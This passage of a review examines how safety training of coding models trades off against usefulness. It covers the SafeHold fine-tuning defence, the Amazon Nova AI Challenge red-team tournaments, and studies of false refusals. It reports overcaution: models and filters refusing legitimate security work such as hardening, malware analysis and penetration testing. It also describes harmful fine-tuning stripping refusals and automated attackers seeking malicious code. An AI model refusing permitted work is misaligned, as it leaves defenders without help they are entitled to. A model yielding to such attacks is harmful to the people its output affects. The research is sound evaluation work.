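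Zhou and colleagues report that training preserved coding ability, measured as average pass@1 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Scores on those tests also barely changed when the larger PurpCode model began leaving 37.5% of harmless security prompts unanswered. The MOCHA result therefore suggests that a model can refuse much more often without getting worse at routine programming, but it is weak evidence about how much the added refusals would hinder a security engineer.

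CodeLlama-70B is the only case here with both a large safety gain and a suitable test of false refusals, and the result is worrying. It improved the most of the CodeLlama models at refusing attacks, but it also refused 70% of Meta's borderline prompts. Its training may have caused so many false refusals for reasons unrelated to the safety gain, since it was also larger than the other CodeLlama models and Meta didn't run a controlled comparison.

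### SafeHold and harmful fine-tuning

Developers also need models to keep refusing harmful requests after later training. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few hundred harmful examples can remove most of its refusals. In November 2026, Tian and colleagues published SafeHold, a defence for the company to apply during the customer's training. Its eight ordinary-language safety examples come from AdvBench, and all have the same short refusal as their answer.

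At every update, the company minimises the customer's training loss plus two safety terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}}$$

The anchoring term keeps the model's first-word preferences close to those it had before the customer's training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\log\frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

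Here $q_i(v)$ is the probability that the original model gave to token $v$ as the start of its answer to request $i$, and $p_i(v)$ is the probability that the current model gives it. The term is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and grows as they become more different.

The refusal-path term trains every word of the refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{path}} = -\frac{1}{8K}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log P_\theta(y_c \mid x_i, y_{<c})$$

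The refusal has $K$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_K$, and $x_i$ is one of the eight requests. The term rewards the model for continuing a refusal it has already begun. DeRTa, by contrast, trains a model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

### Recognizing harm without sustaining a refusal

Tian and colleagues designed the two terms after studying how refusals fail. Even after harmful fine-tuning made models fulfill nearly all malicious requests, simple classifiers could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' activations for 300 requests of each kind.

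The researchers trained new classifiers for each model, so the result shows that information about harm is still present, but not that the model uses it in the same way as before, or at all.

After fine-tuning on harmful cybersecurity examples, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B sometimes began an answer with a refusal and then produced harmful content. This happened on 52 of the 68 requests for which the model had a 60% to 90% probability of opening with a refusal. SafeHold trains the whole refusal for this reason. A grader that reads only the first sentence could therefore badly overestimate a model's safety.

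That failure may not be the main one, however. SafeHold's main experiments used harmful training data on general subjects. After training on it without a defence, the average probability of opening with a refusal fell from 52–92%, depending on the model, to 3–7%. Those models rarely began a refusal, so they had few to sustain.

The general data also weakened refusals of malicious-code requests more than either of two cybersecurity datasets did, so harmful compliance learned from general examples carried over to code. SafeHold's results suggest that refusals can carry over too, at least when the malicious-code requests are written in ordinary language.

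### SafeHold's results

The table shows averages for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The harmful-answer rate covers three sets of malicious-code requests.

| Model | Harmful answers | False refusals, XSTest | HumanEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| With anchoring only | 71.9% | 13.6% | 36.7% |
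| With the refusal path only | 43.3% | 5.8% | 40.7% |
| With both terms (SafeHold) | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

Both terms seem to matter, since combining them works much better than using either alone. On its own, training on the whole refusal works better than anchoring. SafeHold also did better than the five rival defences in the study, the safest of which, LiSA, left a harmful-answer rate of 47.4%.

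The comparison with the models before fine-tuning is more informative than the comparison with undefended ones. SafeHold made the models safer than they were originally in 13 of 15 combinations of model and test. Since they started at 52.0%, this is a substantial gain in refusing malicious-code requests, of a kind that wasn't possible from PurpCode's starting point. False refusals on XSTest did not increase.

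But XSTest has few questions about programming, and Tian and colleagues didn't use the CyberSecEval prompts or XSCode. PurpCode's larger model answered 93.2% of XSTest's harmless questions appropriately at the same stage when it failed on more than a third of the harmless security prompts. A similar problem in SafeHold could easily have gone unnoticed. The 2.73% also counts only full refusals, not partial ones.

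Training on harmful examples made the undefended models fulfil 95.1% of malicious-code requests, yet they also fully refused 59.0% of harmless questions. One would expect such training to reduce refusals of every kind, and Tian and colleagues don't explain the result. SafeHold's large advantage over undefended training on false refusals therefore deserves little weight.

The coding result needs similar caution. SafeHold averaged 10.24 points higher on HumanEval than undefended fine-tuning. Undefended fine-tuning lowered the original models' average by 3.78 points, so that part of the difference is avoided damage. The other 6.46 points are an improvement over the original models.

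| Model | HumanEval before fine-tuning | No defence | SafeHold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67.7% | 62.8% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2% | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.2% | 30.5% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 60.4% | 65.9% | 69.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.3% | 0.6% | 15.9% |

Three of the models account for nearly all of the improvement. Mistral solved 12 of the 164 problems before fine-tuning and 26 afterwards. Harmful examples on general subjects and eight refusals are unlikely to have taught it to program. The more likely explanation, as suggested earlier, is that the test could extract and run more of the programs after training. The figures are good evidence that SafeHold didn't damage the coding ability HumanEval measures, but poor evidence of an improvement in that ability.

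The low rate of false refusals also depends on the weight given to the refusal path. When Tian and colleagues halved this weight, the average rate on XSTest rose from 2.7% to 13.3%, and when they doubled it, the rate rose to 15.7%. The default was the best of the three settings for all five models, and the researchers cite these same test results to support choosing it. A company using SafeHold on a new model would have to find a suitable weight itself, and might see more false refusals than the researchers report.

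Such a company would also care about its honest customers, who will usually far outnumber the malicious ones. The main experiments used only harmful training data, so they don't show whether SafeHold would make it harder for a customer to teach a model a legitimate programming task.

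## A tournament that scored safety and usefulness together

Liu and colleagues chose their own tests for PurpCode, as Tian and colleagues did for SafeHold. Developers had much less control over testing in the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, for which Liu and colleagues built PurpCode. Rival teams supplied the harmful prompts, and Amazon decided how to measure usefulness.

### How the tournaments worked

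*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament between ten university teams selected by Amazon. Five teams built coding assistants that had to withstand attack, and five built automated attackers that posed as users. Every defending team started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which Amazon had trained for the event. The Carnegie Mellon team's report, *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable* (Naik, Xie and colleagues), calls this model intentionally "weakly-aligned", which left the defenders plenty of room to improve its refusals.

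In each of three tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, so each defender faced 1,000. Each conversation had at most five prompts and five answers. The attackers couldn't inspect the model's weights and didn't know which team they were facing. Defenders had to answer within 45 seconds. They could add small models and simple rules around the main model, and could pass a request through several versions of the main model in turn.

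An attacker could win a conversation by getting either insecure code or help with a cyberattack. CodeGuru, the Amazon analyser that Liu and colleagues also used, scanned any Python code in the answers for security bugs of medium severity or worse. If it found none, three cybersecurity experts read the conversation and voted on whether the assistant had complied with a malicious request. To spare the experts from analysing every program, Amazon told them to judge the attacker's intent. Any code in reply to a malicious request counted as a failure, even if it was harmless.

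### The defence score

Amazon tested usefulness on separate sets of harmless requests. One set contained general questions about cybersecurity, such as what types of malware exist. Another contained short programming problems with automated tests. Later sets added everyday tasks, such as querying a database, and harmless prompts from the attacking teams. Some of the everyday tasks came after malicious requests in the same conversation.

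For each set, Amazon expressed the defender's result as a percentage of the starting model's and capped it at 100, so a team couldn't earn extra points by making the model a better programmer. The average over the sets is the usefulness score $U$. If $D$ is the percentage of conversations that the defender won, its overall score is

$$S = D \times \left(\frac{U}{100}\right)^4$$

In the first tournament, one defender won 87.1% of its conversations but had a usefulness score of only 74.66. Its win rate was multiplied by $0.7466^4$, or about 0.311, which gave it an overall score of 27.06 and put it fourth. The third-place defender won only 50.3% of its conversations, but it was as useful as the starting model, so its overall score was also 50.3.

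A model that refuses everything scores zero. The fourth power also heavily penalizes smaller losses of usefulness. If a defender with full usefulness that wins 80% of its conversations gave up one point of usefulness, its score would fall by about three points. To break even, the extra caution would have to win it another 33 conversations out of 1,000. Sahai and colleagues chose the formula after trying several others, because it gave the incentives they wanted. It doesn't estimate how much a false refusal harms a programmer.

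### Refusals and insecure code in one number

The table shows the results of the third tournament. Each defender had 1,000 conversations, and technical failures such as timeouts counted as losses.

| Place | Insecure code | Malicious help | Technical failures | Conversations won | Usefulness | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 143 | 3 | 0 | 85.4% | 99.0 | 82.1 |
| 2 | 167 | 4 | 0 | 82.9% | 99.5 | 81.3 |
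| 3 | 99 | 32 | 119 | 75.0% | 99.1 | 72.3 |
| 4 | 190 | 73 | 0 | 73.7% | 98.9 | 70.5 |
| 5 | 440 | 66 | 2 | 49.2% | 95.3 | 40.6 |

Most of the losses came from insecure code, which has little to do with refusal. The last-place defender gave malicious help slightly less often than the fourth-place one. In the second tournament, the defender that failed least often on malicious requests, in 8 of 1,000 conversations, came third because it wrote insecure code in 345. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which team did best at harmlessness training.

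Across all five defenders, conversations with malicious help fell from 587 of 5,000 in the first tournament to 237 in the second and 178 in the third. Conversations with insecure code rose from 967 to 1,378, then fell to 1,039.

Better refusals probably explain much of the fall in malicious help, but the attackers also changed what they asked for. Sahai and colleagues report that both sides concentrated more on insecure code as the competition went on. The experts also never saw the conversations that CodeGuru had already flagged, so some malicious requests may have been counted only as insecure code. Amazon didn't publish how many conversations contained a malicious request, so we can't turn these counts into harmful-answer rates.

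The defenders had also trained on attacks from earlier tournaments. Their opponents could invent new attacks, which makes this a harder test than a fixed set of prompts, but many attacks resembled ones the defenders had already seen. Sahai and colleagues think training on past attacks is why the rankings changed so much between tournaments. Successful attackers gave the defenders more examples to learn from, and defenders that did badly had more of their own failures to train on.

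CodeGuru was not very consistent. In *SECURELION*, the Columbia University team's report, Peng, Zhao and colleagues scanned the same 48,441 Python files in two ways. CodeGuru found 2,120 problems when they compressed each file separately, but only 668 when they put all the files in one archive. The comparison between defenders may still be fair if Amazon scanned everyone's code the same way, but the absolute rates of insecure code are less reliable.

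We also can't learn much from the tournament about code-formatted requests. Attackers could write in English or in readable code, but Sahai and colleagues don't report results separately for each.

### Carnegie Mellon

Naik and colleagues used two versions of the starting model. One reasoned about a written safety policy and then answered or refused. The other rewrote any code in the answer to remove security bugs.

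To train the answering model, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write more varied and complicated versions of attackers' prompts from earlier tournaments. The rest of the method resembled PurpCode's rule learning, except that a much stronger model wrote the reasoning and the answers. The table compares several sets of training data.

| Training data | Safe answers to attack prompts | Coding problems solved |
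|---|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 81.8% | 50.24% |
| First tournament, policy on malicious requests only | 96.7% | 56.8% |
| Second tournament, secure-coding policy added | 96.3% | 69.6% |
| Second tournament, policy not cited to the user | 96.5% | 68.8% |
| Both tournaments, policy not cited to the user | 97.6% | 64.4% |

Safety and coding both improved a great deal, but the coding gain probably came from imitating a stronger model, so it doesn't show that harmlessness training leaves coding ability intact. Naik and colleagues didn't train a version on only that model's ordinary coding answers, so we can't tell whether the safety examples added to the gain or reduced it. The gain was also smaller on a private set of coding problems from the second tournament, where the score rose from 48.4% to 54.4%.

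The safety figures would probably be lower for new attacks, because they come from replaying attack prompts from the first two tournaments, which were also the source of the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses.

The last two rows of the table show a trade-off most clearly, because they differ only in whether the training included data from the first tournament. The extra data raised safe answers by 1.1 points and lowered coding by 4.4. Most of the coding scores fit a test set of 250 problems. If that is the size, the drop is 11 problems and could be due to chance. Naik and colleagues chose the version without the extra data.

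They also tried adding Amazon's usefulness prompts to the training data and told the stronger model not to refuse them. They report that scores on those same prompts consistently fell, but give no figures. This is surprising, since harmless examples reduced false refusals for Xue and colleagues. Such examples may help only if the answers suit the model being trained.

The team's scores in the live tournaments were more mixed. Its first system kept only 61% of the starting model's score on coding problems and came last. In the second tournament, its coding score returned to the starting model's level, malicious help fell to 1.5% of conversations, and the team came second.

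In the third tournament, the team's defender had 119 technical failures. Its repair model had learned to write very long programs, often over 1,000 tokens, and many answers timed out. If all 119 conversations had ended safely, the team would have won 86.9% of its conversations, more than any other team. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that users might not want a few lines of code to grow into hundreds for the sake of security, but the usefulness score of 99.1 did not reflect this problem.

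### A reward that discourages needless refusals

After the third tournament, Naik and colleagues continued training the answering model with reinforcement learning. For an answer that a judge model considered harmless, the reward was

$$r = m \cdot \frac{a}{5} \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{800}{x}\right) - v$$

Here $a$ is the judge's helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, and $x$ is the answer's length in tokens. The penalty $v$ is 1 if CodeGuru finds a bug and 0 otherwise. The factor $m$ is 1 if the answer and a reference answer from Claude both contain code or both don't, and 0.5 if only one does. A harmful answer scored −1, or −2 if its code also had a bug.

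A complete and secure program of reasonable length therefore gets a reward of 1, and the same program with a bug gets 0. If Claude wrote code and the model refuses, a helpfulness rating of 1 gives the refusal a reward of 0.1. So writing code gets a higher reward on average than refusing whenever the code has more than a 10% chance of being secure. Under PurpCode's reward, that threshold is 80%.

Even so, the first run lowered the coding score on one of Amazon's sets by 10%. The team then added coding problems with a separate reward that subtracted a point whenever the model failed a problem it used to solve. With that change, they report almost no loss of usefulness on Amazon's public tests. Like PurpCode's results, this suggests that developers should reward working code directly if they want to keep coding ability during safety training.

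### Columbia

SecureLion, the system that Peng and colleagues built, has three main parts, all trained from Amazon's model. The first reasons about the user's intent and writes an answer. An output guard then checks, without access to the user's request, whether the answer could help an attacker. Finally, a repair model fixes security bugs in the code.

Peng and colleagues replayed 5,000 prompts from the third tournament. The starting model gave 2,115 malicious or insecure answers, and SecureLion gave 495. SecureLion scored 51.06% on coding problems, compared with 43.31% for the starting model.

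These figures are less convincing than live results because the attackers couldn't respond to the new system's answers. GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the answers that SecureLion learned from, also judged which answers were malicious. As with Carnegie Mellon, the coding gain may have little to do with safety, since the training data included 62,000 ordinary coding examples alongside 135,000 about cybersecurity.

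Peng and colleagues did measure how much each part contributed to the fall in malicious answers.

| Version | Malicious answers in 5,000 | Coding problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 942 | 43.31% |
| Trained answering model | 642 | 51.59% |
| With reasoning about intent | 523 | 52.45% |
| With reasoning and the output guard | 200 | 51.06% |

Training the answering model, including its reasoning, removed 419 malicious answers, or 44%. The output guard, a separate filter, removed another 323, more than two fifths of the total improvement. The result for the whole system therefore greatly overstates how much the model learned to refuse.

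The repair model removed about 76% of the insecure answers, but it more clearly hurt coding, lowering the score from 52.45% to 48.56%. The headline score of 51.06% matches the score with reasoning and the output guard, so it seems to exclude the repair model. If the repair model lowered that score by about the same amount, the full system would score around 47%, still above the starting model.

The loss in coding performance would have been much larger without training examples of secure code that the repair model should leave alone. A version trained only on insecure code removed 83% of the insecure answers but cut the coding score to 34.37%. It had learned to change code that was already secure, much as a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse harmless requests. Carnegie Mellon's repair model caused no loss on its coding test after reinforcement learning with a judge that checked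 whether each fix preserved the program's function, so some of Columbia's loss was probably avoidable.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether written instructions could replace training. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single instruction to replace a risky function with a safer one changed coding scores by less than two points. A longer list of replacements lowered the HumanEval+ score by 13.4 points and the MBPP+ score by 7.5. This makes it more plausible that the long safety instructions in PurpCode's evaluation lowered the starting model's scores.

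### AlquistCoder

*AlquistCoder*, by Kobza, Černý and colleagues, describes the system from the Czech Technical University in Prague. A small classifier sorts each request as benign, sensitive or malicious, and the main model gets different instructions for each category. Another classifier checks the code in the answer and can send it back for revision. The team trained the main model on about 700,000 mostly synthetic examples, then used preference training.

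In the table, every row after the first is for the complete system. The last column shows how often the system refused a harmless request that followed malicious ones in the same conversation.

| Version | Coding problems solved | Security questions answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 51.2% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.2% | 87.2% | 26.0% |
| First preference-trained version | 56.9% | 93.8% | 36.5% |
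| Second preference-trained version | 55.3% | 95.0% | 1.7% |

The first preference-trained version looked excellent on the first two tests but refused more than a third of the harmless requests in the third. After one refusal, a programmer might have found the assistant unhelpful for the rest of the conversation.

To correct this fault, Kobza and colleagues wrote preference examples in which the better answer helped with a harmless request and the worse one refused. These examples probably explain most of the drop to 1.7%. The change barely worsened results on the other tests in the table, and in the team's own tests the final system also wrote secure code slightly more often. But the examples targeted one known pattern, and the team counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so the low figure doesn't mean false refusals had disappeared in general.

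The false refusal test from *CyberSecEval 2* supports that caution. The complete system refused 12.0% of the harmless security prompts, while the main model without its classifiers refused 3.87%. If the team used all 750 prompts, the classifiers caused about 61 more refusals. The classifiers also made the code slightly more secure, raising the pass rate from 92.59% to 94.01% on one test and from 89.17% to 89.46% on another, but for a security engineer that gain seems too small to justify the extra refusals.

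### What the usefulness score missed

AlquistCoder's extra refusals would hardly have shown up in Amazon's tests. On three of Amazon's usefulness sets, the input classifier wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of requests. The sets included security questions, but many were general ones that no sensible filter would block. A defender could therefore score nearly perfectly on usefulness and still refuse a substantial share of people doing security work.

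The cap on usefulness could also hide false refusals. Carnegie Mellon's chosen model solved 68.8% of one coding set, compared with 50.24% for the starting model. It could have refused 27% of the problems it was able to solve and still received full marks on that set. On the private set, where the gain was smaller, it could have refused 11%. There's no sign that the model refused nearly that many, but the score wouldn't have shown it. With a stronger starting model, fewer such refusals could have gone unnoticed.

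The competition also scored only Python code, so a team could give up help with other languages with little effect on its score. AlquistCoder's preference data trained the model to refuse to translate insecure programs from other languages into Python, on the grounds that it was a Python assistant. That may have been sensible in the tournament, but a programmer moving an old system to Python would lose the help they needed.

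### The final and Amazon's conclusion

Four defenders and four attackers reached the final in June 2025. Its first round was another automated tournament. In the second, eight experts worked in pairs to attack the assistants by hand and judge their usefulness, then chose the winners together. The manual round was useful because people could notice problems that the fixed tests missed.

The Illinois team behind PurpCode won and AlquistCoder came second, according to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025). Sahai and colleagues describe how the final worked but give no scores for it, so we can't tell from the placings whether Illinois won because its entry refused malicious requests better, wrote more secure code, or was more useful. The Illinois entry also had simple text filters around the trained model.

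In the same announcement, an Amazon executive said the challenge had shown that developers needn't choose between safety and utility. Sahai and colleagues claim only that the two may not conflict when the aim is to avoid insecure code. This narrower claim is better supported, because a model can write more secure code without refusing any requests, whereas a model that refuses more malicious requests risks refusing more legitimate ones by mistake. The three teams' coding scores suggest that refusal training needn't make a small model worse at routine programming, at least when the training also includes good coding examples, but AlquistCoder's results show that false refusals remained a problem.

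### The 2026 challenge

The 2026 challenge moved from short programs to web applications. Under Amazon's rules, coding assistants change and extend an existing application over several messages. Automated tests check whether the requested features work, and attacking teams then try to exploit the finished application. This should measure security more realistically than CodeGuru's warnings, because it tests whether someone can break the application. A defender's rank again depends on both usefulness and security.

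The new format also follows some of the organisers' earlier advice. Sahai and colleagues had recommended more frequent tournaments to even out swings in the rankings, and Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six rounds between March and August before a September final. CIIRC CTU, AlquistCoder's Czech institute, says its team returned as one of ten from five countries. Amazon planned to announce the winners in October.

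Sahai and colleagues also struggled to update the usefulness tests as quickly as the attacks changed, and suggested giving the attacking teams part of that job. In 2026 those teams build simulated honest users as well as attackers. But they earn credit when the assistants complete the honest users' tasks, so they have more reason to write clear requests than ones that an assistant might wrongly refuse. The simulated malicious users, which the defending teams build, try to get security holes into the application. An assistant could resist them well and still agree to write malware for someone who asked for it directly.

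## False refusals in real programming and security work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied requests from real honest users, whereas Amazon's 2026 challenge relies on simulated ones. The 2,390 requests come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, treated every request as legitimate and so counted every refusal as false.

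### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

Three models from 2024 refused 291 of the students' 2,390 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These rates may not compare the models fairly, because each request probably went to only one model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have received harder ones. If all three had answered every request, there would have been about 870 refusals.

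The refusal rate varied much more between kinds of work. Models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means configuring a computer to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about finding vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an incident, but none about analysing logs. The paper doesn't give the number of requests of each kind, so 43.8% could be as few as 7 refusals out of 16.

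Models also refused more often when a request used words associated with attacks. Campbell and colleagues listed 11 such words, including "exploit" and "payload". Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained a listed word and 11.2% of the others. The researchers call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they only sorted requests by keyword and didn't match them by task. Requests that mention an exploit may well be riskier than requests that mention a log file, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

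The listed words also cannot explain most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one, and that about 255 of the 291 refusals were of requests with none. The researchers found that a statistical summary of a request's whole meaning predicted refusals far better than the listed words and statements of authorization did. They conclude that models respond to a general resemblance to harmful requests. This fits the research on refusal triggers, but words that appear in 5% of requests could not have predicted most refusals, however strong their effect.

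The detailed results are less certain because of how refusals were counted. Campbell and colleagues searched the answers for stock phrases, then checked the search against 200 answers that three of them had labelled by hand. The search flagged 50% of these answers as refusals, while the labellers marked only 35%. Given the reported agreement, the search must have wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 refusals.

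The researchers describe their rates as upper bounds for this reason. But the hand-labelled sample contained a much higher share of flagged answers than the full set. If the sample's error rates for flagged and unflagged answers held in the full set, the wrong flags and missed refusals would nearly cancel out, and the overall rate would be about 12%.

The errors are less likely to cancel out within each kind of request. One phrase the search counted, "potentially malicious", could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware, so the rates for malware analysis and for requests with attack vocabulary are probably too high.

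It is also unclear how severe the counted refusals were. According to the paper, the 12.2% includes vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as well as outright refusals. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, instead describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says vague answers would raise the figure.

### Why saying "I'm authorized" didn't help

Students who said they had permission, for example by saying they were on the defending team, got more refusals. The refusal rate was 21.8% with such a statement and 11.6% without. This could be partly because people mention permission when they are about to ask for something that sounds dangerous.

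To test for that, Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite requests without the statement of permission, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but it rests on about 130 requests and around 11 fewer refusals. The paper describes the rewritten requests as ones that models had refused. If the researchers rewrote only those, chance could lower the rate but not raise it, since a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The paper doesn't report rerunning the original requests, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

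Requests with both a listed word and a statement of permission had the highest refusal rate in the study, at 50.0%. The published rates suggest this was about 5 of 10 requests, which is too small a sample to support much of a conclusion.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of permission may signal to the model that the task is sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them. Some distrust is reasonable, since a model in a chat window can't check who is typing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 treats it as a weakness that the new model accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Still, a user who truthfully claims permission shouldn't get less help than one who doesn't mention it.

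Campbell reports that describing damage that was already happening did seem to make models somewhat more willing to help defenders, but the benefit disappeared if the request also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of permission. The post gives no figures for this.

The study can't identify the training that caused any of these refusals, because the researchers tested finished models. The three models differ in their pretraining data, size, safety examples and reward methods, and any of these could affect how they treat a question about malware. To find the cause, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differ only in their safety data, as in the DeRTa experiments, and then give each copy the students' requests.

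We also don't know whether the refusals hurt the teams. Campbell and colleagues say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result.

### A developer's tests of malicious and legitimate coding requests

The models in the competition study are now two years old, but developers' own tests offer more recent evidence. Anthropic publishes a test that measures how often models refuse malicious coding requests and how often they succeed on legitimate ones. It uses 61 malicious requests, such as requests for malware, and 61 that are harmless or dual-use (useful for both attack and defence), such as scanning a network or testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each model works as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and receives every request ten times. The September 2026 card gives these results.

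| Model | Dual-use and harmless requests fulfilled | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to help in about 10 of 610 attempts at legitimate requests (61 requests, ten attempts each). It may have occasionally refused several different requests, or refused a single request all ten times. Repeating each request reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers, but it doesn't make the 61 requests more representative of programmers' work.

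Opus 5 fulfilled the most legitimate requests and also the most malicious ones, which is consistent with the expected trade-off. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 refused the same share of malicious requests, but Sonnet 5 failed on 19 attempts at legitimate requests, compared with 6 for Mythos 5. Two models can therefore be equally strict with attackers and still differ in how much legitimate work they obstruct, though the difference here could come from only one or two requests.

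Comparisons over time are rougher because Anthropic has changed the test. Anthropic reports in its card for Sonnet 5 that the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. *Claude Code*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model refused 96.7% of malicious requests and fulfilled 92.8% of legitimate ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.9% and fulfilled 97.5%.

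If the tests are at all comparable, Mythos 5 scored about six points lower than Mythos Preview on malicious requests and about six points higher on legitimate ones. Most programmers would be better off with that change, but whether it was good overall depends on how many requests of each kind the model receives and how much harm the malicious ones would do.

Tests on broader subjects show lower failure rates than even the best of these results. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports that the model refused 0.23% of harmless requests about sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5's refusals were mostly about a few subjects, including cybersecurity, so refusals can be a noticeable problem for security engineers even when the average rate is very low.

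### Filters that act outside the model's training

Anthropic ran the Claude Code test without the extra filters that surround some of its models in ordinary use. The figures therefore measure refusals that come from the model and its instructions, not how often the filters block help that the model would have given.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser filters and is for vetted users. The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations, checks all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then assesses the flagged conversation, and whether it is blocked depends on both that assessment and the probe's result.

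When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. This is less disruptive for a programmer than getting no answer, but it leaves little or no advantage in using the newer model for security work. Anthropic found that its filters fired so consistently on cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable's filters block penetration testing, legitimate work in which a security tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. The Claude Code test counts checking websites for vulnerabilities as a task the model should help with. A model can therefore score 98% on that test while its filters stop a customer from getting the same kind of help.

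Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on a use that the filter was not meant to block. A penetration tester whose request goes to Opus 4.8 is worse off, but by this definition the filter worked correctly. Published reductions in false positives may therefore mean little to people whose work the filter deliberately restricts.

Anthropic has changed that boundary at least once. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for vulnerabilities in source code, but the filter still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The rule seems sensible, but it will sometimes block legitimate work, such as a company checking software it bought.

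### How often the filters interrupt legitimate work

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the filters redirected fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct redirections, so the share of sessions redirected wrongly can't be higher. It also averages over all users, including people who never write code, so the rate for programmers could be higher. The share of requests redirected was probably lower, because a session may contain many requests.

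The rate was probably much higher for security specialists. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5 refused security-related requests especially often in independent testing by Vals AI, and that these requests then went to the older model.

The release of Fable 5.1 in September gave an unusually clean measurement of how much filters reduce programming performance, since Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. Kelly reports on a software company's blog that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes through the command line. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) attributes the gap to Anthropic's cybersecurity filters firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

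The 5.1-point gap means that about 8% of the tasks Fable would have solved went unsolved because of the filters. The filters probably redirected a larger share of tasks than the gap suggests, because Opus 4.8 would have solved some of those it took over. BestHub, a secondary source, reports that they redirected about 20.9% of tasks for Fable 5 on an earlier version of the test, but this number needs confirmation.

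Terminal-Bench tasks aren't typical programming, however. Agents working at a command line install software, change permissions and inspect running programs, as attackers also do. The 5.1-point gap is good evidence that filters can damage harmless technical work, but it is a poor estimate of how much they slow down someone building a website.

The filters have since become less intrusive. Anthropic tested them on a sample of real conversations about cybersecurity that another model had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Pogorelec gives the drop as about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those two subjects made up nearly all of the earlier blocks, cybersecurity would have accounted for roughly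 three quarters of them.

Anthropic says the new filters are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were presumably mistakes or cases of little risk. But the drop in blocks doesn't show this by itself, because a more lenient filter would also block less. The percentages also don't show how often the new filters are triggered.

Filters and trained refusals need different fixes. A developer can loosen a filter, or lift it for a particular customer, without changing the model, as Anthropic does for users of Mythos. Reducing trained refusals usually takes more training, with the risks to coding ability that earlier sections describe. Users may find it hard to tell the two apart. According to paddo, when users complained in the summer that Fable 5 had become worse, its weights hadn't changed, but a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

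### Why a small rise in false refusals affects many people

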